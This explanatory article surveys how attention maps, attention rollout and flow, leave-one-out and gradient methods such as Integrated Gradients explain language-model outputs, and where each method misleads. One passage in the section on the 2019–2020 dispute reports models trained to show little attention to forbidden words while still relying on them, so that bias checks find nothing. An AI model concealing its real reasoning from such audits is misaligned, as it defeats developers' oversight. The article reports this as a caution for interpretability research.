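# Feature attribution, sensitivity analysis and attention maps as combined tools for explaining language models

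## What do attention maps, feature attribution and sensitivity analysis each measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why the model called one restaurant review positive and another negative. Researchers therefore use tools that relate a single output of a trained model to the words of the input. Three kinds are common. Attention maps show where the model moved information from as it computed the output, feature attribution divides credit for the output among the input words, and sensitivity analysis changes the input and measures how the output responds. These tools measure different things, but they are easy to confuse because each usually produces a text with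 some words coloured more strongly than others, as if all three measured a single quantity called importance. Understanding why they differ requires a rough idea of what happens inside the model.

### From tokens to logits

Almost all language models today are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The paper's English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training (512 numbers in the paper's base model). A stack of layers then revises these vectors.

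*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the revision as a running sum. Each position in the text has its own vector, and each component of each layer reads the current vectors and adds back a result computed from them. The components are either feed-forward networks, which work on one position at a time, or attention heads, which bring in information from other positions.

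A head does this in two steps. It multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. To update position $i$, it compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into shares with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

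The attention weight $a_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one position add up to 1. The number of entries in each query and key vector is $d_k$, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The sum stops at $i$ because a model that writes from left to right cannot use later tokens.

In its second step, the head sums the value vectors, weighted by $a_{ij}$, to get $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. Another matrix then maps the result to the running vector's dimension so that the model can add the two. Token $j$'s contribution therefore depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

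The original model had six layers with eight heads each, and every head computes its own set of weights. Later layers work on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so by the middle of the stack, the vector at the position of the word "dog" may carry a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, which has a column $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is a logit for each token, its raw score as the next one. Since everything up to this point was addition, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit as a sum over components:

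$$\text{logit}_w = \Big(x_n + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{feed-forward outputs}\Big) \cdot u_w$$

Here $x_n$ is the last token's starting vector. The formula leaves out that many models also rescale the vector just before this step. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Three questions about one output

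An attention map is a picture of the weights $a_{ij}$, for one head or several combined. It shows where a head took information from, and in what shares. It records an intermediate step and is not specific to any output, so the map for the last position is the same whether one wants to explain the logit of "positive" or "negative". A single map also covers only one layer, which is why Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, recommends raw weights for checking what one head does but advises against using them to measure what mattered for the output. Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention can serve as an explanation at all.

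Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define feature attribution as distributing credit or blame for one number, the model's output $f(x)$, among the features of the input $x$. Most methods in their survey divide up the difference $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a neutral baseline input such as a blank text, and they differ in their rules for splitting it. If the shares add up exactly to that difference, the method has the property of completeness.

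Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's output changes when its input changes. The simplest form, leave-one-out, removes or masks one token and records how far the probability of the answer drops from its value on the full text. Doing this for every token in a text of $n$ tokens takes $n$ runs in addition to the run on the full text. Each drop is a measured effect, but the drops need not add up to the effect of the whole text.

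*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses "sensitivity analysis" more narrowly, to mean only the squared gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each input number. The paper warns that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis shows what makes an image more or less a car, whereas a decomposition of the output shows what makes it a car. This warning also applies to sensitivity analysis in the wider sense.

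In practice, the families overlap. Ferrando and colleagues list leave-one-out as an attribution method, since it also produces one score per token, and gradients are used in both attribution and sensitivity analysis. It helps to sort methods mainly by the question each is used to answer, rather than by label.

The three methods can give very different results for the same prediction. Suppose a model labels the review "The soup was wonderful and the waiter was delightful." as positive. An attention head in a late layer could put most of its weight on the full stop, because earlier layers may have gathered the tone of the whole sentence at that position. An attribution method with a blank text as its baseline could split the credit about evenly between "wonderful" and "delightful". Leave-one-out could show little effect for each word, because either one alone keeps the review clearly positive.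 Only deleting both would change the label. All three results would be correct, because the attention map shows where the head puts its weight, attribution divides credit for the output relative to the baseline, and leave-one-out measures how the output changes when a single word is removed.

### Choosing a target and a unit

Each of these questions is incomplete without a specified output to explain. A language model produces tens of thousands of logits at each step, and an explanation needs a single number as its target.

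The logit of a single token is the simplest choice, but it has no absolute scale. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a word that raised them all equally would earn credit for a change that made no difference. Many studies therefore use the log-odds, the difference between the logits of two tokens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out a practical advantage. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share, and the constant cancels in a difference:

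$$\log P(t) - \log P(s) = \text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_s$$

A logit difference of 1 means the model favours one token over the other by odds of about 2.7 to 1. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set this as the minimum for the errors they tried to explain in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, partly because running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

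The choice of target changes the explanation even when the model, the text and the output stay the same. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" alone usually highlight the word just before it, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". A contrastive method, which explains why the model chose "barking" over another word, highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". Yin and Neubig also tested both kinds of method on sentence pairs in which grammar determines the decisive word, such as "teenagers" when the choice is between "themselves" and "herself". Contrastive scores identified the decisive word better overall, while ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers.

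When explaining a whole answer, the natural target is the answer's probability, which is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. This covers the full text but doesn't separate the evidence for the answer's content from the evidence for its wording. Much research avoids this problem. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) notes that many works explain only the first token the model produces, which in a free-form answer may be just "The".

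Tan and colleagues looked instead for the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, together with an alternative that would have returned the model to a correct path. Among more than 900 failures by small Qwen3 models, they found a usable pair for 41 per cent of the mathematics errors but only 17 to 21 per cent of errors in coding, instruction following and agent tasks. Their criteria were strict, but the figures suggest that many mistakes have no obvious single token to explain.

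The unit is the piece of input that receives a score, which can be a token, a word, a sentence or a document. When a method divides a total among the units, one can add their scores, as Montavon and colleagues do with the pixels of an image, so a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores. Scores from deletion do not add up this way. In the soup review, each adjective scores close to zero when deleted alone, but deleting the sentence that contains them removes all the evidence.

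Chlenski and colleagues measured how much the choice of text unit can matter. They ran leave-one-out on eleven models with yes/no questions about short passages, then compared the effects between models. The median squared correlation between models was 0.451 with sentences as the unit and 0.168 with single words, although the models agreed on the answers as much as before. A claim that two models rely on the same evidence may therefore hold for sentences but not for words.

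Some evidence lies in the relationship between parts of a text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases. In a fact-checking task, the important thing may be that "Los Angeles County" in one passage matches "the most populous county in the USA" in another, and separate scores for each word cannot show that match.

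### White-box and black-box access

A researcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can see its activations, the intermediate results of a run, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Attention maps require white-box access because attention weights are activations, and so does any attribution method that uses gradients. Black-box access is enough for leave-one-out, which only requires sending the model a changed text.

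What a user can measure in a black-box model depends on what its interface returns. Some interfaces return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is enough to compute the log-odds between "yes" and "no" if both are included. Chlenski and colleagues could study GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces gave no log-probabilities. If an interface returns only text, a user can still see whether a deletion flips the answer, but can't detect a smaller shift from a single run.

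Tan and colleagues argue for examining a model's internals because outputs alone may not reveal the cause of a wrong answer. The same error can arise because the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, gave too much to an irrelevant one, or has a bias in its internal representations. But more access does not guarantee a better explanation. In experiments by Chlenski and colleagues, attention patterns revealed very little about the effects of deletion, which anyone with log-probabilities can measure without access to the model's internals.

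### Faithfulness and plausibility

A coloured text can convince readers and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that the model never used.

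Asking people whether an explanation looks right, or showing that it helps them, therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Yin and Neubig's grammar test calls for similar caution, because a method scores well by finding the word that should determine the correct form, and a model can produce that form in some other way. In the soup example, most readers would prefer the highlighted adjectives to the highlighted full stop, but their preference is not evidence about the model.

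Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so any method will fail on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the verdicts vary with the task and the model. Reading the coloured text as a list of separate contributions relies on one such assumption, that the parts of the input act independently of each other, which is false when two adjectives can each stand in for the other.

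## What does an attention map show, and what does it leave out?

An attention map takes the least extra computation of the three kinds of explanation, because the model already computes the weights and a researcher only has to save them. But each attention head produces its own map, so BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 maps for every text. For a text of 100 tokens, each map holds 10,000 weights. To show which words mattered, a researcher must either pick one head or combine all of them into one picture, and both choices lose information.

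### Drawing one head

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, an open-source tool that draws attention at three levels of detail. The head view prints the text twice, in two columns, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that the head takes information from. A line's colour identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with one row per layer. The neuron view shows how the individual numbers in the query and key vectors combine into a weight.

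For the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", the head view shows one head of GPT-2 that connects each word to the word before it. Another head seems to spread its weight over all the earlier words. The neuron view shows that this second head's weights fade with distance and that its queries hardly differ from one token to the next, so the pattern depends on the words' positions and very little on the words themselves. BertViz thus shows well how a weight arises. It does not draw the value vectors, which Vig left to future work, so it can't show what a head does with the tokens it attends to.

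### From many maps to one

The simplest way to combine heads is to take the mean or the maximum of their weights. Suppose that one of a layer's twelve heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it 0.01 each. The mean is about 0.08, which hides the one head that attended almost entirely to this token. The maximum is 0.9, but taking the maximum also highlights every token that any one head weights heavily, perhaps only because it precedes the current one. Some methods learn how much each head should count instead of using a fixed rule.

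A mean over layers has a further problem, because the weights in later layers refer to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens. They start from the fact that a layer adds its heads' output to the running vector, so a position keeps its old content while it takes in new content. To represent this, they average the layer's attention matrix $A$ (itself the mean over heads) with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position keeping what it has. They then multiply the results for all $L$ layers:

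$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,\cdots\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A_2 + I)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of what has reached position $i$ came from token $j$.

A model with two tokens and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. The first token can only take information from itself. The second gives the first a weight of 0.5 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two, and keeps the rest for itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, these weights become 0.25 and 0.1:

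$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.325 & 0.675 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout therefore gives the first token a share of 0.325 in the second token's final vector. Layer two adds 0.1 directly, and the other 0.225 is what remains of the 0.25 that arrived in layer one. The total is close to the plain mean of the two weights, 0.35, but multiplying the attention matrices without the identity matrix would give 0.6. The result thus depends heavily on the assumption that old and new content always mix half and half, which nothing in a trained model guarantees.

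Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that can pass from a token to a later position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, 0.1 can pass by one route and 0.25 by the other, for a total of 0.35. This equals the mean in a network this small, but not in general. Flow takes far more computation than rollout, and by the paper's estimate, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

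To see whether either method improves on raw weights, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then ranked the tokens by leave-one-out, putting a blank in place of each, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. The averages over 2,000 sentences were:

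| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights track the ablation scores well in the first layer, where each vector still belongs mostly to one token, and hardly at all from the second layer on. Rollout and flow recover most of the agreement. But these results come from a small model trained for a task in which one word decides the answer. In DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model tested on the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation between final-layer attention and gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, a gain too small to be of much practical use.

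Both methods also need care with models that generate text from left to right, because Abnar and Zuidema tested only models in which every token can attend to the whole text. In the two-token example, the first token cannot attend to the second, so any share that reaches the first token stays there. If the second token gave the first a weight of 0.5 in every layer, rollout would assign the first token a 97 per cent share after twelve layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method that suppresses attention and measures the effect, reports an average precision of 23.1 for an adapted rollout on a question-answering dataset, against 73.7 for its own method. It also rejects flow as requiring too much computation for large language models.

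### What the weights omit

Rollout roughly corrects for the mixing of tokens, but it uses only attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which relies on the method, therefore treats rollout scores as a description of how attention passes information along, not as the exact path of the model's internal vectors.

The most important thing an attention map leaves out is the value vector that each weight multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.3. The map would show the first token as eight times as important. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions two repairs, both of which require more than the saved weights. Kobayashi and colleagues account for the size of the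 transformed vectors, and Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the head's output.

Attention weights also don't show whether a word supports the output or counts against it, because a head can take information from either kind of word and the weight is positive in both cases. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences, the subject was "article" and a later noun was "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, yet rollout and flow gave fairly high scores to both nouns, even though the plural one could only have counted against that prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares several methods on a single review. Both the mean and the maximum attention weight over heads ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the gradient methods did, and neither did LIME, which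 fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's responses to altered texts. LIME and one of the gradient methods could also mark words as counting against the predicted label.

Finally, a head's map doesn't show whether later layers amplify, cancel or make no use of what the head adds to the running vector.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, leaving out the value vectors matters most at the first token. Many heads give most of their weight to this token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80 per cent of all attention in Llama 405B went to the beginning-of-text marker on a typical prompt.

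Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3. On ordinary text of 64 tokens, 77 per cent of heads in GPT2-XL and 99 per cent in LLaMA3-8B did so. The share in LLaMA3-8B was still 91 per cent on random tokens, so this heavy attention to the first token, called an attention sink, cannot depend on the meaning of the text. The researchers found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters.

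The softmax function explains at least part of this. Since the weights must add up to 1, a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to collect. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a different function that lets the weights add up to any amount, and no sinks appeared. They also found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the start marker, which has the shortest value vector of all.

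This inactivity seems to help the model. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors if they had also removed the start marker. They argue that sinks keep deep models from blending all their tokens into one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the marker can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it, even though many of the heads that use it contribute little to any particular task. Ablation could therefore make the start marker look very important, although the marker contains no information about the subject of the text.

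Correcting for the sink by leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 can exaggerate a head's influence. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows mathematically that the weight outside the sink also controls how strong the head's output is. Suppose a head puts 0.95 on the start marker and 0.04 on "wonderful". After rescaling, "wonderful" has a weight of 0.8 and looks decisive, although the head contributed very little. Sinks also aren't always at the start. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found them at words of little meaning in no fixed position.

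### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions before most of them knew about attention sinks, and they mostly used simpler models than today's. A typical model was a classifier with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. Because there was only one set of attention weights, it was natural to display them over the text as the reason for the prediction.

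Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this habit in two ways. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out, on tasks that included sentiment, medical records and question answering. Average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, and with leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed much better with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the mixing of words before the attention layer is a main cause of the low agreement.

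Jain and Wallace's other test changed only the trained model's attention weights. For a negative film review, the model had given much of the weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that neither set of weights could be the reason for the prediction. The method found no such alternatives for patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few indicative words determine those predictions.

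*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) applies an easier test, asking only whether attention weights identify which of the attention layer's own inputs matter, whatever those inputs may have absorbed from other words. Serrano and Smith removed inputs by setting their weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the input with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences, it left the decision unchanged for at least 84 per cent of the texts in each of four datasets. They then ranked the inputs by attention or by gradients and removed them from the top down until the decision changed. For every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking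 did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but disputed the experiment that used alternative attention weights. They argued that a model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights that researchers choose separately for each text are not an explanation the model could have produced. They also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, in which case finding another does not refute it.

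Four experiments support the reply to different degrees. Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all attention weights at the same value. For one set of news articles, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling weights the model does not need proves nothing about attention, so they dropped both news datasets. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without interference. On the diabetes data, attention varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights there less remarkable.

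Next, they trained a whole adversarial model to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked on all four remaining datasets with no real loss of accuracy, although the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Last, they passed both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task.

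The reply refutes the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it does not show that they are faithful, because a word can be useful for the task in general without having determined this model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the alternative weights should concern anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction. Pruthi and colleagues raise a more serious worry. They trained models to put little attention weight on certain forbidden words while still relying on those words, so a developer who checked such a model's attention for signs of bias would find none.

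*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a position paper without experiments of its own, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. It observed that most studies aim to show a developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Gradients and ablation address that question directly and cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. Gradients need only one additional backward pass through the model, so saving computation is a weak reason to use attention instead. Bastings and Filippova also doubted that the dispute over attention had examined the right task. Random attention weights do little harm in text classification, but a translation model gets much worse if all its attention weights are equal. Results from text classification might therefore not carry over to models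 that depend on attention, as today's transformers do in every layer.

### A test on generative models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) examined the question in models that generate text. They studied articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers believe help a model retain earlier context. If attention to these tokens matters in itself, more of it should improve the model's predictions. They added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

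Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, they improved by up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances but worsened by up to 1.5 points over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they worsened by up to 5 points. But inserting new commas at the boundaries between clauses helped in some of the models. The researchers suggest that a new comma gives the model another position for gathering information, while more attention to an old comma only copies more of what is already there. They placed the comparison tokens at random positions, so part of the benefit may come from where the commas were placed.

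The models are small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya list several other weaknesses. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, so sinks may have absorbed the extra weight over the longer distances where they found no benefit. The results for both LLaMA models come from only two runs each. Because they pushed all heads equally, they could also have missed a few heads for which attention to these tokens matters a great deal.

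Another of their arguments is weaker than they suggest. They report that the speed at which average attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves a fact from earlier in the text. As their best evidence, they cite OPT-1.3B beating LLaMA-3.2-1B by 84 to 58.5 per cent at 80 tokens. But attention falls faster in the LLaMA model, so we would expect it to score lower if attention did matter. The experiment with added attention is better evidence. It supports the limited conclusion that, in these models, the average attention weight on a kind of token is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions would improve if that weight were increased.

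### Uses that remain

Attention maps are still useful for studying the heads themselves. Some heads behave the same way across many texts, and a map is the quickest way to notice this. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows a GPT-2 head that takes information mainly from the previous token, and Vig found others that pick out verbs, the items of a list or the parts of an acronym. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is a similar case. The attention weights are direct evidence for claims about where a head takes information from, and the objections about value vectors and later layers do not apply to those claims.

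Attention maps can also suggest what to test. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question." and let it continue after "She" or "He". The continuations implied that "she" was the nurse and "he" the doctor. In one head, "She" gave much of its weight to "nurse", while "He" gave more to "doctor". That makes the head a good candidate for the source of the stereotype. To test this, a researcher would have to switch the head off and see whether the continuations change.

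## How do gradient-based methods assign importance to words?

Gradient-based methods follow the whole computation from the input words to a single chosen output, such as the logit of "positive", whereas an attention map covers only one step inside the model. These methods use backpropagation, which is also used to train language models. Backpropagation works backwards from the output through the layers, calculating how steeply the output responds to each number it depends on. Training uses this procedure to adjust the model's weights, but to explain an output, researchers keep the weights fixed and look at how the output responds to the vectors that represent the words.

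### The gradient and its length

Gradient-based methods measure how the model's output responds to small changes in a word's vector, since the word itself cannot change by a small amount. If $x_t$ is the vector the model looks up for token $t$, and $f$ is the chosen output, then the gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the vector. A slope of 3 means that raising that number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. One forward and one backward run through the model give the slopes for every token in the text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a short translation prompt on one graphics card, the forward run took 0.069 seconds and the backward run 0.027 seconds.

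A coloured text needs one number per token, and the simplest choice is the gradient's length:

$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert$$

Liu and colleagues show that this length is proportional to the largest change in the output that a tiny nudge of fixed size could cause. That nudge might not move the vector towards any other word or a blank. The length is also never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports the output or counts against it.

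### Gradient times input

The next method multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to and adds up the results for each token:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t$$

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, multiplying each input by its gradient gives its exact contribution. An input of 3 with a weight of 2 contributes 6, and a negative product lowers the output. A transformer is not linear, so the method has to assume that the slope at the actual text stays the same as the input shrinks to zero.

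Attention breaks this assumption because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the same vectors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single number $X = 3$, a query of $4X = 12$ and a key of $5X = 15$. Their product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero would lower it by 180. But the slope of the product at $X = 3$ is 120, so gradient times input gives $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true change.

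The opposite error occurs when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from ReLUs can have an output that equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give $x$ a score of 0, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

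The same happens with the soup review if "wonderful" and "delightful" each add 1 to $x$. With both words present, the output is on its plateau, so both score 0, as they do under leave-one-out.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get round the flat region by measuring the slope at many points on a straight line between a baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the distance between the two:

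$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is $2 \times ½ = 1$, the whole rise. In the soup version, each adjective gets ½. The method also corrects the double counting in the product of query and key. There the slope grows evenly from 0 to 120, so the average is 60 and the score is $3 \times 60 = 180$.

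The case for Integrated Gradients rests mainly on mathematical properties. Sundararajan and colleagues found that experiments could not show whether a strange attribution came from a faulty method, odd behavior in the model, or side effects of altering the input. They therefore named two properties that any good method must satisfy besides completeness, the exact split of $f(x) - f(x')$. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the example above, while any complete method passes. Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every input must receive the same scores, however each computes its output.

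Many curved paths from baseline to input also satisfy these properties, so the properties alone do not uniquely identify Integrated Gradients. The 2017 paper argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but other researchers have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of properties that uniquely identify the method within a class of attribution methods.

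The fact that only one method has certain properties is no reason to want those properties. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs can be added, split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

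A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each needing a forward and a backward run. According to the same paper, 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the true difference, but a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough points. With five points, the saturation example gives 0.8 instead of 1, so more points are needed.

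### The baseline problem

Because of completeness, the scores are only as meaningful as the baseline. If a model's log-odds for "positive" are 1.5 on the baseline and 2.0 on the review, the scores account for only the 0.5 difference. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A black image works well for object recognition, but text has no obvious equivalent.

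For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline in which every word's vector is zero. Neither this baseline nor the points on the line between it and the actual input correspond to real text. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents no importance. For the translation system, the baseline keeps the markers at the start and end of the sentence and sets the other vectors to zero.

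Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along this line in a LLaMA-3.2 model. When the vectors are at about 1 per cent of their full length, the input is almost blank, and attention sinks concentrate the gradient on the earliest tokens. The gradients are also large at these points, so these points dominate the average. Further along, function words such as "and" often score highest. In a sentence that the model continued with "liberal", Integrated Gradients obscured "Columbia", the word that the plain gradient had highlighted. Treating "Columbia" as the right answer is a judgement of plausibility, but the shift towards early tokens looks like an artefact of the nearly blank inputs.

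Experiments give conflicting results on how much harm this does. Liu and colleagues deleted each method's top-ranked tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, it fell by an average of 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 1.12 for gradient times input on passages that need long-range context. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found the reverse with a related deletion test on LLaMA 2-7b, where Integrated Gradients scored 4.05 on Wikipedia text and gradient times input only 0.18. Part of the conflict may come from the first study's method. It scored each token by the length of its vector of contributions, which discards the signs and therefore loses completeness, and it used only 20 points for Integrated Gradients.

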